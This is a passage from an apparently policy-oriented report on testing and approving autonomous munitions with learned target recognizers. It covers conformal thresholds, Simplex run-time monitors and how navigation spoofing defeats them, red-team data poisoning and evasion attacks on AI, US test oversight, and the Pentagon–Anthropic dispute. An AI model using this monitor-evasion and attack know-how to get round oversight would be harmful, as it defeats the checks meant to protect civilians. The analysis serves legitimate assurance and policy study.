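The munition must also locate its target in the picture. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the boxes that detectors draw around objects on the road. A box has four coordinates, and a 90 percent guarantee for each gives only a 60 percent guarantee for the whole box, because the four errors may occur in different pictures. The measured figures for the whole box were between 69 and 75 percent. A 90 percent guarantee for the whole box would require 97.5 percent for each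 coordinate.

One of their detectors had been trained on a different data set from the one used in the test. It met the guarantee after they recalibrated it with labeled pictures from the new data set. An army could do the same when it moves the munition to a new region, if it can get labeled footage there first. Recalibration would make the stated uncertainty more accurate, but it would not make the recognizer better at telling tanks from buses.

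### One warhead, thirty minutes

Designers can limit a weapon's effects without understanding its learned target recognizer. Suppose a munition may attack only inside an assigned area, must stop after 30 minutes, and carries one warhead. Ordinary code controls the arming switch, and the recognizer can only request an attack. Even if the recognizer classified every object as a tank, the munition could make at most one wrong strike, inside that area and within the 30 minutes.

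None of these limits makes that strike less likely to be wrong. In the search area described earlier, with 10 armored vehicles and 500 other objects, about 23 percent of the objects that score above a threshold of 0.80 are not armored vehicles. Suppose the munition passes all 510 objects in 30 minutes, in random order and at a steady average rate, and attacks the first one above the threshold. It will almost certainly attack something, so the chance of a wrong strike is about 23 percent. If the commander cuts the search to three minutes, the munition finds nothing to attack on a third of its flights. The chance of a wrong strike on any given flight therefore falls to about 15 percent, but about 23 percent of the strikes it does make are still wrong.

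The location of the box matters more than its size. The same recognizer would be wrong in only about 1 percent of its attacks over the desert in the earlier example, but that lower rate depends on someone knowing what is in the desert that day.

A limit on target type depends on the munition's recognizer, whereas a clock can enforce the deadline and an empty rack can enforce the number of shots. A rule to attack only armored vehicles is therefore only as reliable as the recognizer's ability to identify them. Designers can add a cruder check that does not depend on the recognizer, such as a magnetic sensor that blocks the warhead unless there is a large mass of steel below. This could protect a tent or a person on foot, but probably not a bus.

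A cap on strikes does not limit casualties, since one strike could hit a bus with 40 people aboard. A smaller warhead would limit the harm to people nearby. The cap also applies to each munition separately, so an army that launches 100 of them risks up to 100 wrong strikes unless someone also limits the number of launches.

### Monitors that can overrule the recognizer

A run-time monitor enforces limits while the weapon operates. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

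*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller needs only a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or return it to safety. It does not have to do the same job as the learned controller. The munition's safe controller might break off a dive, disarm the warhead and fly to an empty field, all without recognizing vehicles.

The monitor has to act before the munition breaks a limit, so it must predict what will happen next. Suppose a dive takes six seconds and a vehicle can travel at 20 meters per second. The vehicle could move 120 meters before impact, and the munition's position may be off by another 30 meters. The monitor should therefore block attacks on any vehicle within 150 meters of the edge of the box. In a box two kilometers square, that leaves 72 percent of the area available for attacks.

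These predictions depend on a model of the world, as do those in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026). If a car travels at 35 meters per second instead of 20, the munition could hit it up to 90 meters outside the box, unless the monitor detects the higher speed in time to break off the dive. Reviewers can at least read and challenge the assumption about speed, which they can't do with the recognizer's parameters.

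Simplex also suits weapons whose models change often. Engineers developed it partly to allow safe updates to running systems. If the army retrains the recognizer but doesn't change the monitor, safe controller or arming switch, the evidence about those parts remains valid. But for each new version, engineers would have to repeat any proof about the recognizer's outputs and recalculate any conformal threshold.

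A monitor can prevent only the dangers it can detect. It can compare the munition's position with a boundary, but to stop an attack on a bus, it would have to identify the target as a bus, which is the recognizer's task. Designers could give the monitor a simpler test. A city bus is usually about 12 meters long and a tank's hull about 7, so the monitor could block attacks on any vehicle with a body longer than 9 meters. That would protect most city buses but not minibuses, cars or ambulances.

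### Shared sensors and jammed navigation

The veto is much less useful if the monitor measures length with the same camera as the recognizer. Suppose the recognizer mistakes 1 bus in 1,000 for a target, and the monitor catches nine in ten of those errors. If a wet lens does not affect the monitor, 1 bus in 10,000 gets past both. But if a wet lens causes half of the recognizer's errors and makes the monitor miss all of them, about 5.5 buses in 10,000 get past. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor because plain duplicates remain vulnerable to the same faults. A laser rangefinder would help, though fog could affect both it and the camera.

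The limit on area depends on navigation, which an enemy can attack. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and the munition can usually detect the loss. It can then estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows. If the error grows by one meter per second, a conservative monitor will widen its 150-meter margin at the same rate, and after about 14 minutes the margin will cover the whole box. The monitor must then block any attack, so the jamming protects the enemy's tanks but does not cause a strike outside the box.

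Spoofing is more dangerous because it supplies false signals that look genuine. If an enemy shifts the munition's apparent position by a kilometer, the monitor could approve attacks up to a kilometer outside the box, and its records would still show that every limit held. A second source of position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, could reveal the spoofing. But if the recognizer and this position check share the munition's only camera, smoke or snow could disable both.

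The time limit is more reliable, since the munition can carry its own clock. But by itself it limits area only weakly, because a munition flying at 40 meters per second can travel 72 kilometers in half an hour.

The US Department of Defense allows a munition to seek further input from an operator instead of stopping. That input may be unavailable because jamming can also cut the radio link, so the munition needs a way to stop by itself. An operator's override depends on the same link, and it also requires the operator to notice the mistake before the dive ends.

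### Which of the directive's demands each method can meet

Directive 3000.09 does not require any of these methods by name, but each can provide evidence that a system meets some of the directive's requirements, under conditions a reviewer can check.

| Demand | Method that helps | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep engagements within the intended time and area, or stop | Conventional limits and a run-time monitor | The clock, the position and the monitor's assumptions are right |
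| AI that is "robust according to design requirements" | Formal verification | The requirements specify the pictures and the size of the changes |
| Minimize the probability of failures | A conformal threshold, or a monitor with a different sensor | Field conditions match the calibration sample, and the sensors do not fail together |
| Minimize the consequences of failures | Limits on shots, launches and warhead size | The limits cover the whole operation as well as each munition |
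| Account for risks to non-targets | Separate calibration for each group, and careful choice of area | Engineers have listed the groups, and the commander knows what is in the area |
| Ability to disengage a system that shows unintended behavior | A monitor or an operator's override | Something other than the recognizer can detect the behavior in time |
| Function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | None of them for the recognizer as a whole | An enemy can choose scenes outside both the proof and the calibration sample |

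The directive calls for weapons that minimize both the "probability and consequences" of failures, and a program office could easily offer evidence about consequences as if it covered both. If an army launched 200 of these munitions into the busy search area with the threshold at 0.80, it should expect about 45 wrong strikes. All of them could occur inside the box, before the deadline and within the limit of one shot per munition.

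## What evidence can a reviewer demand, and who can produce it?

A program office seeking approval for the munition must put its evidence in writing. Two Department of Defense documents describe most of what a reviewer can ask to see. Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Program managers and test agencies must follow it, although the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for weapons on that office's oversight list. The department's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems is advisory, but it lists in more detail what testers cannot yet do. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's developmental test office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging."

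The manual focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, such as the munition's recognizer. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore only partly cover a munition that had learned its search pattern through reinforcement learning in a simulator.

| Item | Requirement it answers | Weak version | What a strong version still leaves unshown |
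|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions envelope | Function as anticipated in realistic conditions | "Day and night, all weather" | Whether troops will stay inside it |
| Data sources and gaps | Data sources that personnel can audit | A total number of pictures | What the model learned from them |
| Results by condition, with bounds | AI that is robust "according to design requirements" | One accuracy figure | Performance in combinations nobody tried |
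| Results against an opposing team | Function against adaptive adversaries | A fixed set of altered pictures | What a more skillful enemy would find |
| Record of simulation checks | Realistic testing | A certificate of accreditation | Behavior in scenes with no live comparison |
| Logs and monitoring plan | A monitoring regime, and tests after changes | A promise to "monitor performance" | Errors that nobody sees |
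| Assurance case | "Sufficient confidence" in the whole weapon | A collection of favorable results | Hazards its writers missed |

### The envelope and the data

A useful envelope for the munition might consist of daylight, no rain or fog, no snow on the ground, a search height of 500 to 1,500 meters, and open country with fewer than five civilian vehicles per square kilometer. A crew can check most of these conditions before launch. If the envelope is defined as "all relevant operating environments," nobody can tell when the munition is outside it.

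A good envelope is hard to write. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable, partly because their writers cannot know what situations the system will encounter. The guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios in the billions or trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 300 years.

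The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which usually covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. For ten factors with ten settings each, fewer than 200 well-chosen scenes are enough. The test would include snow with a wet lens at least once, but it could miss an error that occurs only with snow, a wet lens and dusk together. One scene per pair is also too few to establish an error rate.

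The manual requires a data card, a short document that explains where the data came from, how people collected and labeled it, and what it is for. A companion model card lists the model's intended uses, measured performance and limitations. The most useful part of the recognizer's data card would be a count of different vehicles by type and condition, because the total number of pictures would not show which vehicles or conditions have too few examples. If the card lists 400,000 pictures of civilian vehicles but only 11 different ambulances, none of them in snow, the reviewer can ask for pictures of more ambulances or exclude snow from the envelope.

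Reviewers can't fill every gap in the evidence by requesting more data. According to the guidebook, realistic data on how adversaries will behave in a future conflict does not exist, and adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers. Engineers could generate synthetic images instead, but the guidebook lists the credibility of such data as another difficulty.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded free software for some of this work through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program. DataEval finds duplicates, outliers and imbalances in a set of pictures, and differences between two sets. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters real pictures to imitate blur, haze or a different camera, and HEART generates deliberate attacks on a recognizer. These tools make a first round of tests inexpensive. But adding haze to a summer photograph doesn't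 show what the road looks like in other seasons, and no tool can count ambulances that nobody has labeled as ambulances. The manual refers testers to the same office's Responsible AI Toolkit for checks against the department's ethical principles.

### Test results and the opposing team

The manual calls for metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of the objects it labels as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

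In the earlier example with the threshold at 0.80, the recognizer had 98 percent accuracy, 85 percent recall and 94 percent precision in the test. In the search area, where armored vehicles are much rarer, its precision is 77 percent, so the test precision alone would mislead a reviewer. The program office should report the false-target rate and the mix of objects along with any precision figure.

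Testers should also break the results down by condition and give the number of trials and the upper bound beside each rate.

Engineers often compress a model to fit on a small onboard chip, and the manual tells testers to consider how this affects its performance. Laboratory results from the full-size model are weak evidence of how the compressed version will perform. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, also cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance, so the reviewer also needs results from flights with typical crews.

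On those flights, testers can measure predictability almost directly. Under the manual, they evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions across the operating envelope, and when the system leaves the envelope. They could give a crew 50 mission plans, ask what the munition will do in each, and compare the answers with what it does. If the crew is right in 24 of 25 missions over open country but only 12 of 25 near farms, the commander knows where not to rely on the crew's predictions. Neither document specifies a passing score.

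The manual's rules for survivability and lethality testing require an opposing team, playing the enemy, to attack the AI itself. The team must try data poisoning, which corrupts the training data; evasion, which deceives the model in use; and interrogation and extraction, which draw information out of the system.

The report on these attacks should state what the team knew about the recognizer, how many attempts it made and how its results changed. Suppose the munition misses 20 percent of vehicles in the team's first round, 45 percent in the second and 65 percent in the third. The team is still improving, so more rounds could raise the miss rate further. A program office that stopped after the first round could truthfully report a miss rate of 20 percent.

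According to the guidebook, assumptions about an adversary's behavior may not represent real threats, and few proven techniques exist for testing whether a system can diagnose and reduce its own vulnerabilities.

### Simulation checks and monitoring

The reviewer needs a simulator's accreditation certificate and the paired simulated and real results behind it, because a simulator can match reality on average and still be badly wrong. Suppose tanks under nets score 0.90 on average in both simulated and real flights. In the simulator, every tank scores between 0.86 and 0.94, so with the threshold at 0.80 the munition finds them all. In real flights, three-quarters of the tanks score 0.97 and one-quarter score 0.69, so the munition misses one tank in four. The guidebook recommends statistical comparisons of the variability as well as the average, which would reveal the difference.

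It also recommends government-owned simulators that run the weapon's actual software. However, it describes current tools for realistic, operationally representative simulation of autonomous systems as undeveloped or "in their infancy."

After a weapon is fielded, evidence comes from logs. The manual requires the program manager to set criteria that trigger new testing. Testers must enable timely detection of distribution shift, which the manual calls data drift, and support automatic alerts and rollback to an earlier version of the model. For the munition, a plan might forbid launches if a detector flags more than 5 percent of vehicles in a week as unfamiliar, or after a second confirmed strike on the wrong object. Without such limits, the decision to stop launches falls to people who may be under pressure to keep using the weapon.

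The guidebook recommends more testing after the military has accepted a weapon, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many failures with serious consequences are very rare. This monitoring is a sensible addition to earlier testing, but it finds rare errors slowly, and people may die before it finds them. Suppose 1 launch in 1,000 hits the wrong object and units launch 50 munitions a week. The first wrong strike will come after about 20 weeks on average. If investigators can confirm only one wrong strike in four, the first confirmed case will come after about 80 weeks on average, and by then there will have been about four wrong strikes.

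### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case connects all this evidence to a decision. Its writers start with a claim about the weapon and divide it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. They also explain why the evidence is good enough. The guidebook tells them to record "defeaters," or reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one.

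For systems with a learned component, the guidebook recommends AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces documents that fill in part of a template argument.

1. Engineers work out from the weapon's hazards what the learned component must contribute to safety. For the munition, they might require less than a 1 percent chance per mission of treating a civilian vehicle as a target.
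2. They turn this into measurable requirements for the model. If a mission passes 500 civilian vehicles, the recognizer may mistake no more than about 2 in 100,000 of them for targets, and the engineers must state the distances, angles and light in which this has to hold.
3. They show that the training and test pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they set aside a verification set that the model's developers do not see.
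4. They train the model and record why they chose its design and settings.
5. People who did not develop the model check it against the requirements, mainly with tests and sometimes with formal proofs.
6. Engineers install the model in the weapon, check that it still meets the requirements with the real camera and chip, and show how the rest of the system copes with its remaining errors.

If the model fails at one stage, the engineers return to an earlier one. A recognizer that misidentifies too many buses in stage five might need more pictures of buses, a different design or an easier requirement. Easing the requirement would mean changing the weapon's envelope or accepting more risk, and the argument has to include the reason.

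Writing an assurance case can expose a missing step in the argument, because the engineers have to explain how the evidence supports the requirement. For example, a program office might have 2,995 error-free trials, which is good evidence that the recognizer mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, but the mission requires a rate 50 times lower. If the two figures were in separate reports, the gap could go unnoticed for years. AMLAS does not set an acceptable chance of error per mission.

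It is also hard to say how much confidence a whole case deserves, as the guidebook concedes. A conclusion that depends on many well-supported claims can still be fairly weak. If it depends on five claims and the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the reviewer should be about 77 percent sure that all five are true, assuming the doubts are independent. If they are not, the figure could be as low as 75 percent.

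### Arguments written to confirm

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias. Someone trying to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

Her concern has a military precedent, although it involved no machine learning. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork, and left about 40 percent of the hazards open.

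Leveson argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Defenders of assurance cases reply that a good case already includes this effort, because its writers must look for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and reviewers can add their own. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the documents, but recommended making them shorter and clearer and calling them "risk cases."

The guidebook accommodates both views by recommending assurance cases as well as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Leveson helped develop. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the deaths of bus passengers. They map who or what controls each part of the system, then look for commands that could cause those losses. For the munition, one such command is a launch into a box that a crew drew before refugees started using the road, a hazard that the recognizer's error rate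 would not reveal.

The defenders' reply is convincing only if some of the people looking for defeaters have no stake in approval, have access to the weapon's data, and have enough time to use it.

### Who holds the data

The company that built the recognizer usually holds the training pictures, the labels and the trained parameters. The guidebook warns that vendors may claim that key data is proprietary and refuse to share it with independent government evaluators. They may also use their own labels and formats, which testers have to decipher.

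Without the training data, government testers can't verify the company's data card or be sure that their own test is fair. The manual requires the independent test set to have no pictures in common with the company's data, but testers can check this only by comparing the two. If a tenth of the test pictures were also in the training set, the measured error rate would probably be too low, and nobody in the government would know.

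Companies have commercial reasons to withhold training data. A large, accurately labeled collection of pictures of armored vehicles is expensive to build and would help a competitor. The manual addresses this through contracts, which should give testers access to the developer's computing environment, training data, trained parameters and training methods. Testers could then inspect the pictures in that environment without receiving a copy. The government has the most leverage before it signs a contract, so the program office has to ask for this access long before there is a weapon to test.

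Testers also need to keep some information from the company, especially the independent test set. Under the manual, the program manager and the testers set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets.

A government that buys a finished munition with no rights to its data can still fly it, have an opposing team attack it, and measure its errors. But the government can't determine what data the recognizer was trained on, and it may not be able to retrain the model without the vendor.

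### What recent trials caught

US Navy trials of drone boats in 2025 revealed faults that tests of separate parts could easily have missed. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which reprints a Reuters investigation, describes a test off California in July. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled one's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats.

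Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment on the accidents.

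An anonymous source gave the causes, and nothing in the account links them to a learned component or to target selection. The trials are still useful evidence about testing. In April, the Navy office that buys these boats had publicized a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels. A demonstration can show that software works once, in conditions its organizers chose, but not what happens when another company's boat stalls in front of the vessel it controls.

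Reviewers also need to know how many tests produced a list of failures. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people about Anduril's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones in tests and combat. A company spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Anduril pushes its systems to the limit in order to improve them.

Development testing is meant to find faults, and it doesn't show that the final version is reliable. Three failures in 300 comparable tests would put an upper bound of about 2.6 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. But if engineers kept changing the software and all three failures came in the 30 tests of the latest version, the bound for that version would be about 24 percent. To know which calculation applies, a reviewer needs a log of the version, conditions and result of every test.

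### Who is left to check

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide an independent check after a series of weapon failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he said it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight.

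*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports that the test office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. These figures include administrative staff but not military staff. The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Army's new rifle is among the programs the office no longer oversees.

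The list of programs shrank by 35 percent, but the number of civilian posts fell by about half, so each post now covers about 3.8 programs instead of 3.0. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raises the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These staff have an interest in the size of their office, but GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced its capacity for oversight.

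Finding people with the right expertise is especially hard for learned components. The guidebook notes that many experienced testers have no training in autonomy, and many specialists in autonomy and AI have never worked in military testing. Automated tools can help a small staff run more tests, and the manual requires as much automation as possible, but a person still has to notice gaps in the evidence, such as a data card that omits ambulances.

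The test office also relies on a data repository managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. GAO found that a stop-work order on the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Cuts to secure workspace also made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO suggested that the department might need its own repository.

The test office may shrink further. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate committee's bill would give it new duties. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a June 2025 news report of an 80 percent cut. As of June 2026, the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

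Congress also requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and it gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the law sets no performance thresholds. The assessments it requires by January 2028 cover only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a specialized weapon with few operators might not be covered.

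An army that wants the munition quickly might buy it through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Test office staff told GAO that the military departments could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing, and the auditors asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programs. The test office's land and expeditionary warfare section, which would presumably review the munition, went from 19 authorized civilian posts in May 2025 to five in January 2026.

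## How predictable must a learned weapon be before a government approves it?

Suppose the program office gives officials a complete and honest file on the munition. Testers are 95 percent confident that, over open country in summer, it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets. Near farms, it mistakes about 1 in 100. Nobody has tested it in snow. Officials could accept every figure and still disagree about whether to approve the munition, because test results don't determine how much certainty is enough.

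Governments, companies and campaigners give four main answers. Some would prohibit any weapon whose effects people cannot predict. The US directive calls for more confidence in a weapon the more harm it could do. Others ask only that the weapon make fewer mistakes than the soldiers or weapons it replaces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in his AI strategy, treats delay as the greater danger.

### Prohibit what people cannot predict

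In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest. By early 2023, more than 70 countries considered a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary and urgent, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one. These countries do not all share the ICRC's wording.

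The argument starts from the law of war, under which a commander has to judge before launch whether an attack will be lawful. To do that, the commander must be able to predict what the weapon will do. If nobody can predict how the munition will behave over snow, a commander who launches it there is risking the lives of people on the road. Human Rights Watch also objects to the directive's statement that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets." The group thinks never engaging might be the right result for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or targets people.

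Critics can answer that "sufficiently" is as vague as anything in the directive, so two states could sign the same ban and field very different weapons. Armies also use weapons whose individual effects nobody can predict, since no artillery crew knows exactly where the next shell will land. Supporters can reasonably reply that the scatter in the crew's firing tables stays the same when there are buses below, whereas the recognizer's error rate might change.

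Their reply on vagueness is weaker, but a ban shifts the burden of proof. An army that had not tested the munition in snow could not use it there, while under the directive officials might rely on their own judgment in place of test results. Such a ban would probably still allow summer launches over open country.

People who object to learned weapons because they are unpredictable could change their minds if crews wrote down forecasts for missions in new places and those forecasts proved right about as often as the crews expected. Others, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, object to machines choosing human targets at all, however low the error rate. Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable."

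### Match the confidence to the harm

The best argument for the directive's approach is the variety of weapons it covers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two examples he gave on a podcast. If the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile, he said, an autonomous counterattack in space would carry little risk, because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Requiring the same evidence for that laser as for a munition used over a town would leave the soldiers unprotected and make few civilians safer.

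Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. It noted that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 one, and considered the phrase weaker than "ensure." More seriously, it objected that under the new wording, a weapon counts as robust enough once the required procedures are complete. This criticism is fair because the directive sets no result that the tests must reach.

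An unnamed Pentagon official answered some of Human Rights Watch's criticisms of the directive at a briefing on January 30, 2023. He said the directive had replaced "shall" with "will" only to follow the department's style guide, and had dropped a reference to "loss of control" for technical accuracy. Human Rights Watch also feared that the new definition of an unintended engagement covered only force against the wrong target. The official replied that the department meant to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, since the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

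The official would not say whether any weapon had gone through senior review. In 2019, seven years after the department created the review, a spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet needed it. None of the replies Human Rights Watch records addresses "sufficient confidence."

Without a fixed numerical threshold, the approach depends on trust in the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, whose job was to update the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he was not very concerned about a new revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. He may be right, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against. Records of which weapons reviewers rejected or sent back, and of how the approved ones performed, would help them judge.

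### Ask whether it makes fewer mistakes than people

Rejecting a learned weapon could lead to more deaths if it errs less often than whatever the army would otherwise use. A gunner who has been awake for 30 hours can mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and an unguided shell can't distinguish between them at all. The United States made a similar case at the UN talks in 2018, arguing that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. The Coons-Reed bill would put a version of this comparison into law, as an exception for weapons that prove safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives.

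A fair comparison must test crews and munitions on the same scenes, with the same time limit and rules of engagement. It must cover both identification and the decision to fire, and count missed tanks as well as wrong strikes. The crews must have the equipment they would use in the field, because the alternative to the munition is probably an operator with a drone and some software rather than a soldier with binoculars.

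Such a trial is practical if people make mistakes fairly often. Suppose crews mistake 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for targets and the munition mistakes 1 in 200. With about 4,700 civilian vehicles for the crews and the same number for the munition, testers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At ten seconds per vehicle, the crews would need about 13 hours of viewing between them. If the rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, testers would need about 4.7 million vehicles for each.

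In the Pentagon's 2024 figures for its Maven targeting software, human analysts did better than the software, so it would have failed this test. But the figures cover identification, not the decision to fire. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses, which the Arms Control Association describes, could supply data on the machines. A comparison with humans would also need equally careful records of their mistakes.

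A weapon with a lower error rate can still do more harm if it is used more often. For example, drones with operators might hit the wrong object in 8 of 100 launches, and autonomous munitions in 5 of 100. But an army that no longer needs an operator for each drone might launch 300 munitions instead of 100 drones, and then expect 15 wrong strikes instead of 8. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that when AI takes people out of the decision, "it becomes easier to kill people," and so easier to go to war.

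Defenders can reply that the extra launches also destroy more tanks, and that commanders can limit launches. To settle this, analysts would need to count wrong strikes per tank destroyed and per month of fighting, as well as per launch.

### Field it, then fix it

On January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy memorandum in which Hegseth declared that "speed wins." He wanted to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, contracting and hiring. He seems to count testing rules among the blockers, because the memo's sentence about them ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," though he could mean only obstacles to testing.

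The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. That might include Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, but the memo is a general AI strategy that does not mention the directive, and the directive has its own waiver procedure.

Hegseth argues for speed so that developers can learn from how weapons perform in use. He wants them to get feedback from the field "within days not years" and to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt." This is a serious argument, because if an enemy changes its camouflage every month, the results of a year-long test may be out of date by the time it ends. Soldiers waiting for the munition also have to fight with something else, and some may die because of the delay.

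Engineers can correct only the errors that someone notices. In the earlier example of 50 launches a week, investigators needed about 80 weeks to confirm an error that occurs once in 1,000 launches. If 1 launch in 20 hit the wrong object, they would confirm the first case after about a week and a half on average. In both cases, confirmation comes after about four wrong strikes.

Correcting a weapon's errors in the field works best when the errors are common, but about 60 test engagements would usually reveal an error that occurs once in 20, without killing anyone. Early fielding therefore helps most with errors that are common in battle but that testers cannot reproduce, such as those caused by a new enemy disguise.

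Advocates of speed could reply that those are the errors that matter in a war, and that an army can field a weapon in stages. It might start with a few launches in empty areas, have an operator approve each strike, and relax these limits as the record grows. That would be much safer than immediate full use, but the memo does not require it. Records of how long units took to discover and correct wrong strikes would be the best evidence for or against early fielding. If investigators later found many unreported strikes, the case for early fielding would be much weaker.

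Congress has not fully accepted Hegseth's view of the tradeoff. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk when it sets security requirements for contractors.

### Anthropic's refusal

Reliability was also at issue in a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

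Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also argued that without proper oversight, such weapons can't match the critical judgment of trained troops. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on reliability, but the department had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described "a basic unpredictability" in AI models that remains technically unsolved.

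Amodei's statement includes no error rate and no test that a model would have to pass, so it is hard to know what would have satisfied him.

The Pentagon's response was mainly about who decides. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael, the CTO, rejected letting a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed." He said the department already had many regulations on autonomy and wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications." He also said that Anthropic offered exceptions for missile defense and drone swarms, but that he refused because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

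Officials were less consistent about whether they wanted such weapons. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About a week later, Michael said on the podcast that he needed a partner to work on autonomy because "someday it'll be real and we're starting to see earlier versions of that."

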